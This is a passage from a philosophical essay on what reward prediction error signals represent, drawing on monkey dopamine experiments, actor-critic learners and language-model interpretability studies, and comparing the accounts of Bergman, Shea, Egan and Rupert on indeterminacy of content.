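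The main interventions also concern value rather than error. In one model, setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single early layer to 0 reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, but left recall of facts largely unaffected. Removing random neurons made almost no difference to accuracy. Xu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary, partly because some of the chosen neurons may just have unusually large activity. When they removed 20% of the value neurons, the activity of a "dopamine neuron" in a later layer no longer followed its usual pattern. This suggests that the dopamine neuron's signal depends on the value neurons, but it doesn't show that the model uses that signal for anything.

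The researchers used the probe trained on errors to guide a search program, which generated four possible continuations at the end of each paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy across three models rose to 72.3%, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative method. But the consumer here is the search program, which the researchers added. The result shows that the model's activity contains useful information about its progress, and a consumer-based theory still needs evidence that the model itself relies on that information.

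*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) describes a case where such evidence is missing. The paper studies verb bias, the tendency of a verb to appear in one sentence structure more than another, such as "gave the girl a book" or "gave a book to the girl". The researchers edited the part that encoded verb bias in steering vectors, which are patterns of activity extracted from a model that can be used to influence its output. The model's preference between structures shifted accordingly. The vectors also encoded error signals that could have driven the model's learning from examples in its prompt, but the model didn't use them when it later produced sentences. These errors concern sentence structure rather than reward, but a consumer-based theory treats both alike. On that theory, they aren't error signals for the model, because the model doesn't use them.

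## What to conclude when more than one content remains

Suppose a researcher has applied the arguments and experiments described so far to one signal, the burst of +0.9 when a monkey sees a light that predicts juice. They rule out several contents, such as "a reward of 0.9 has arrived", but three might remain. The burst could represent that the monkey's earlier estimate fell short of the feedback by 0.9, that its prospects of something sweet have improved by that much, or that its prospects of nourishment have. The researcher's conclusion should depend partly on why more than one content remains.

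### Ignorance and indeterminacy

Sometimes two candidates remain because researchers are ignorant of the fact that would decide between them. The content is indeterminate when more than one candidate still fits even though researchers have every fact that the theory of content mentions.

We don't know whether r in monkeys depends only on taste. To test this, an experimenter could train a monkey with a green light before sugar water and a blue light before an equally sweet drink without calories. If r is 1 for both drinks at first, both lights will come to produce bursts of +0.9. If some weeks later the burst at the blue light has fallen to +0.36 while the burst at the green light is unchanged, then r for the sweetener has fallen to 0.4. Since the taste is the same, r must also depend on something that happens after swallowing. Sweetness alone could then no longer be the content under Neander's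 rule, which ties content to what the producer responds to. If both bursts stayed at +0.9, the same rule would exclude nourishment.

We can't find out some of the missing facts, such as how often the monkeys' ancestors ate sweet things that didn't nourish them. That question still has an answer, so not knowing it is also ignorance.

The content of an actor-critic program's error signal can be indeterminate even though anyone can inspect the program's code and training history. If content is whatever explains a consumer's success, the error at the first reward in training is true by the critic's standard and false by the actor's, like the burst at a monkey's first juice. Further testing can't show which standard determines the signal's content, because the researcher already knows everything relevant about the program. A theorist could add a rule that the critic takes priority, but that would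 change the theory rather than reveal a fact about the program.

Both diagnoses depend on which theory of content one accepts. The experiment with the two lights would do less to settle the matter for a follower of Millikan, who asks which condition made relying on r useful in the past.

### Accepting indeterminacy

One response is to accept the remaining candidates rather than treat them as a failure. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, defends "indeterminacy realism", the view that some representations really lack a unique content. He compares them to vague words. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, yet people use "bald" successfully because it has limits, and applying it to someone with a full head of hair would be wrong.

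Bergman contrasts this with a more destructive kind of indeterminacy, which Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. If a word's meaning depended only on the speaker's intention to go on using it in the same way, the word would have no meaning, because any future use is the same as the past uses in some respect. Teleosemantics avoids this problem because its candidate contents must be conditions that helped to explain past success. Nobody thinks the frog's state represents a distant helicopter, for example. The candidates range roughly in order from features the senses pick up, such as being small and dark, to features that benefit the animal, such as being food.

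This shows at most that indeterminacy would be tolerable. To show that it is real, Bergman develops Papineau's argument about the lack of agreed test cases. Theorists on Millikan's side expect a content to make sense of what the animal does, and those on Neander's side expect it to match what the animal can tell apart. There seems to be no neutral way to weigh these expectations, and Bergman explains this by saying that both sides are right about a real feature of the frog's state. Disagreement alone is weak evidence for indeterminacy, since geologists once disagreed about whether continents move, and there was a fact to find. But the geologists could say what evidence would change their minds, and it is much less clear what would change Neander's or Millikan's.

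Bergman thinks that learning and inference reduce indeterminacy. He imagines a frog that learns not to snap at a dark speck if it has just heard the pop of a pellet gun. If its visual state represented small dark things, the frog would have learned to miss some of them. It seems better to say that the state represented food all along and the frog got better at recognising it. Like Dretske's argument about learned signs, this argument applies to V but not to r if the pathways that produce r are fixed. Much of the indeterminacy in δ would then come from r.

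Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, gives up part of the comparison with vagueness. He describes an indeterminate representation by its "indeterminacy profile", the set of all contents whose conditions it meets. A profile for "tall" might contain "at least 179.9 cm", "at least 180.0 cm" and so on. But this set would have to begin and end at exact heights, and "tall" seems to have no such boundaries. Allowing several profiles doesn't help. If a representation had both {P, Q} and {Q, R} as profiles, it would meet the conditions for P, Q and R, so its profile would be {P, Q, R}. Bergman concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon. The frog's state clearly meets the conditions for two contents, whereas for any exact height it is unclear whether "tall" meets the condition.

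Both vagueness and indeterminacy between contents can affect δ. If the juice contains only a trace of sugar, it may be vague whether it counts as nourishing. If it contains a sweetener and no sugar, it is clearly sweet and clearly not nourishing, but it may still be indeterminate whether δ represents sweetness or nourishment.

Without the support of vagueness, an indeterminate theory has to be judged as any other theory of content would be. Bergman proposes two criteria:

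- **Theoretical adequacy:** the theory should account for the roles that people expect content to play. Content should set a standard that a representation can fail to meet, make sense of the behaviour that the representation produces, and be something that the representation carries information about.
- **Extensional adequacy:** the theory should account for the contents that people actually attribute to particular representations, either by agreeing with them or by explaining why people attribute them.

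On the first criterion, a profile may do better than a single content. Suppose that out of 100 bursts at a light, 90 precede a sweet drink, and 60 of those drinks contain 1 unit of energy and the other 30 contain none. "Something sweet is coming" is then true 90% of the time and "nourishment is coming" only 60% of the time, so the burst is a better indicator of sweetness. But the monkey gains an average of 60/90 ≈ 0.67 units when the sweet content is true, compared with 1 unit when the nourishment content is true, so the nourishment content better explains why the monkey reaches. Bergman takes these two measures from Martinez and suggests adding them to the profile. The burst can then be right in one respect and wrong in another, as when a sweet drink contains no energy.

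That answer raises a problem, because people normally treat truth as all or nothing. Bergman suggests that correctness in a representation may not be the same as truth, and admits that he would then need to explain what people are doing when they call a representation true.

On the second criterion, an indeterminate theory can explain why experts disagree about the frog, since each expert picks out part of its profile. It has more trouble explaining why each expert attributes only one content. Bergman answers that a single content is a convenient shorthand, chosen to suit the researcher's purpose. His basic version of teleosemantics also admits the image on the frog's retina, which almost nobody accepts as the content. For r, it would admit the firing of a taste nerve. Bergman leaves open whether to accept such contents or add a condition that excludes them.

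### Several contents for several explanations

Bergman understands indeterminacy in a way that is close to pluralism, the view that one signal has several contents that serve different explanations. He mentions a precedent in Gunnar Björnsson's account of judgements about likelihood. On that account, judging that rain is likely has one content about the weather (that it will rain) and another about the judge's evidence (that it supports rain). The contents of δ might similarly divide into one about the animal's prospects and one about its estimates.

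Suppose a monkey learns to press a lever for calorie-free sweetener, with r = 1 and α = 0.5, and for simplicity nothing follows the drink. On the first press δ = 1 − 0 = 1, and the estimate rises from 0 to 0.5. On the second press δ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the estimate rises to 0.75. A content about the estimate explains this learning well. Each burst correctly represents how far the estimate fell short of the payoff the brain registered, so the estimate approaches 1.

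Now suppose the monkey spends so much time at this lever that it loses weight. The content about the estimate can't explain the weight loss, because by its standard nothing has gone wrong. A content about nourishment can, because bursts like these helped the monkey's ancestors feed themselves only when they occurred with better prospects of nourishment, as they usually did. The bursts at this lever occur without better prospects, so by that content they are false, and the monkey goes hungry because it relies on them. But the nourishment content can't explain why the estimate approaches 1, since the energy in the drink is 0.

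A pluralist holds that the bursts have both contents, and that the opposite verdicts don't conflict because they concern different conditions. But then the question "was the burst correct?" has no answer until someone specifies a content. For example, a drug that suppressed the monkey's response to sweetener would remove an error about nourishment, but it might create one about the gap between the estimate and the registered payoff. Pluralists also need to limit how many contents they allow. Someone studying how nerve signals reach the dopamine neurons could explain a burst by the signal just before it, and if every useful explanation adds a content, the distal-content problem returns.

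### How much determinacy to expect

Shea expects content to be less determinate in simple systems than in complex ones, because their parts have less specialised roles. The frog's tongue-snapping system gives no reason to distinguish "flying insect" from "flying nutritious object", so a theory that assigned only one of these contents would be too precise. He says the state may have both contents, or one definite content between them that human language can't express exactly. He doesn't choose between these descriptions, and regards the remaining indeterminacy as harmless either way.

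Shea accepts less indeterminacy than Bergman does. In his reply to a review by the philosopher Frances Egan, Shea points out that a fly's being black is not what keeps a frog alive. He therefore excludes "little black thing" as the content if the frog's behaviour persisted because it led to survival. The same reasoning would exclude sweetness as the content of r if the task is to stay fed, but "sugary food" and "nourishing food" might both remain.

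Two further constraints can narrow the candidates before a researcher concludes that the content is indeterminate. Shea argues that if a system treats two states differently, they will generally have different contents. A critic makes a correction twice as large after a δ of +1 as after a δ of +0.5, so "things have improved" is too coarse a content for either. The contents of a system's different parts must also fit together. Shea's example is a system in the prefrontal cortex for choosing by the colour of dots on a screen. One state might represent that most dots are red or that the screen's colour density is mainly red, and another might represent that reward depends on the number of dots or on the density. The system's choices make sense only if both states concern number or both concern density.

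The signals r, V and δ must all be about the same thing for the subtraction to make sense. A researcher who can't decide whether that thing is sweetness or nourishment therefore has one open question about the whole system, rather than a separate one for each signal.

### Content as a gloss

Egan questions whether there is a fact about which content the signal has. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* holds that a computational theory describes a mechanism by matching its physical states to the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function. In an adding machine, the states represent two numbers and their sum. In the system that controls reaching, they represent vectors and the difference between them. On this account, δ has a purely mathematical content. When the light appears, the inputs represent 0.9 (r + γV(s′)) and 0 (V(s)), and the output represents their difference,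 0.9.

The theory also includes facts about the surroundings, such as the correlation between these bursts and juice. According to Egan, these facts and the mechanism are enough to explain how the monkey succeeds. Egan calls the further claim that the burst represents better prospects of juice a "gloss", an informal description that connects the mechanism with the ability researchers set out to explain. In a comment under the post, Egan applies this to the frog. A theorist may interpret the frog's state as "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether the aim is to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival, or how it catches prey. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026) describes the position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* combines realism about the physical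 states with a pragmatic account of their contents.

If Egan is right, a researcher with three contents left over can use whichever one suits the explanation. But many errors then count as errors only relative to a gloss. When the juice reservoir is empty, the burst at the light has the correct mathematical content, because 0.9 − 0 is 0.9. It is a mistake only if someone interprets it as about juice. The thermometer device that opened a vent and the one that adjusted a faulty thermometer also have the same mathematical content, since both subtract one reading from another. Egan would have to explain the difference between them by how they connect to their surroundings.

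Shea replies that causal facts determine the content, regardless of what anyone wants to explain. In his example, a rat sets off from a place in a maze and reaches food, which reinforces the behaviour. A cell in the rat's brain fires at that place, and its firing also correlates with a black dot on the floor there. The rat reached food because it started from that place, not because of the dot. Shea compares this to weighing objects, where volume may correlate with mass but mass tips the scales. He adds that correlations can explain how an animal reliably produces an outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success.

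This is a good reply to the claim that interests alone select the content, because a researcher's interests have no effect on what fed the monkey. It works less well against the narrower claim that interests select among the last few candidates. Shea allows that it may be unclear whether the cause of the frog's survival is a fly or a flying nutritious object. In an actor-critic learner, the causal facts support one content for the critic and another for the actor, and someone who wants a single content still has to choose.

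Others object that neuroscience needs more content than Egan allows. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues that content is explanatory in some parts of the field. Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies argue that researchers can't identify the relevant neural signals without first assigning contents to them. In *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that researchers have to look for activity that follows some variable, such as a feature of a stimulus. But they can do this without settling what the activity represents. The experimenters who found the dopamine burst looked for responses to juice, and finding them left open whether the burst represents juice.

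### Content without success

All the options so far, except Egan's, rely on function or success. Rupert (2021) rejects this reliance in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, although one of his opening examples of a representation is the dopamine signal, which represents the difference between predicted and actual payoff. He argues that cognitive science explains why behaviour departs from a null hypothesis, the pattern expected if the factors under study made no difference. Many of these departures are neither successes nor failures. For example, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to include "lamp" in a list of furniture.

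Rupert proposes treating the relations that might fix content as variables in a statistical model. A researcher could measure how closely a monkey's bursts have correlated with sweetness and with energy, then estimate how much of the monkey's later choices each correlation explains. The result would be a matter of degree, and nobody would have to decide what the signal's function is.

But the method can't separate conditions that always occurred together. If sweetness and energy have identical histories, a model that weights them 0.7 and 0 fits exactly as well as one that weights them 0 and 0.7, or 0.35 each. Rupert would therefore need the same experiments with sweeteners as everyone else. The proposal also leaves unclear when a burst is false.

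Shea similarly objects that scientists of every kind study how variables change together, so such relationships can't show what is distinctive about representation. He thinks the distinctive feature is that misrepresentation explains why things go wrong. He also denies that "success" implies approval, since a correct representation can help someone to catch a falling child or to stab a person in the heart. He accepts that cognitive science explains much more than success, but thinks Rupert is answering a different question, about which behaviour the field covers. To explain why a monkey starves beside a sweetener lever, researchers need a standard by which its signals count as wrong, and Rupert's model doesn't provide one.

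### Reporting the result

A useful statement of the result names the theory of content, because the same evidence can exclude a candidate on one theory and not on another. It also gives the basis for each exclusion. Arithmetic excludes "a reward of 0.9 has arrived" for any system that computes δ and uses it to learn from a cue. Recordings exclude a fixed amount of extra juice, but only for the neurons and animals in the experiment. Neander's rule might exclude nourishment, but only for people who accept the rule, and only if r does not depend on anything that happens after swallowing.

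For the candidates that remain, the statement should include what each explains and when it would make the signal false. For the burst of +0.9 at the light, these are:

| Remaining content | What it helps to explain | Burst when the reservoir is empty | Burst before a sweetener |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier estimate fell short of the feedback by 0.9 | How the critic corrects its estimates | True | True |
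| Prospects of something sweet improved by 0.9 | Why the monkey reaches for any sweet drink | False | True |
| Prospects of nourishment improved by 0.9 | Why relying on the burst usually feeds the monkey | False | False |

All three contents are compatible with the current burst, and they lead to different predictions only when combined with a further theory. On Buckner's view, for example, the nourishment content implies that the burst before a sweetener would probably shrink if the monkey kept learning from the consequences, whereas the sweetness content does not imply this.

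The researcher can then say which disagreements are worth another experiment. The choice between sweetness and nourishment is unsettled partly because we lack evidence, and the test with two lights would help. But if the brain uses the burst as both a critic and an actor would, it may be indeterminate whether the burst's content is about the estimate or about the monkey's prospects. More recordings of the same burst would not settle that, so the researcher should report both contents and the use that supports each.
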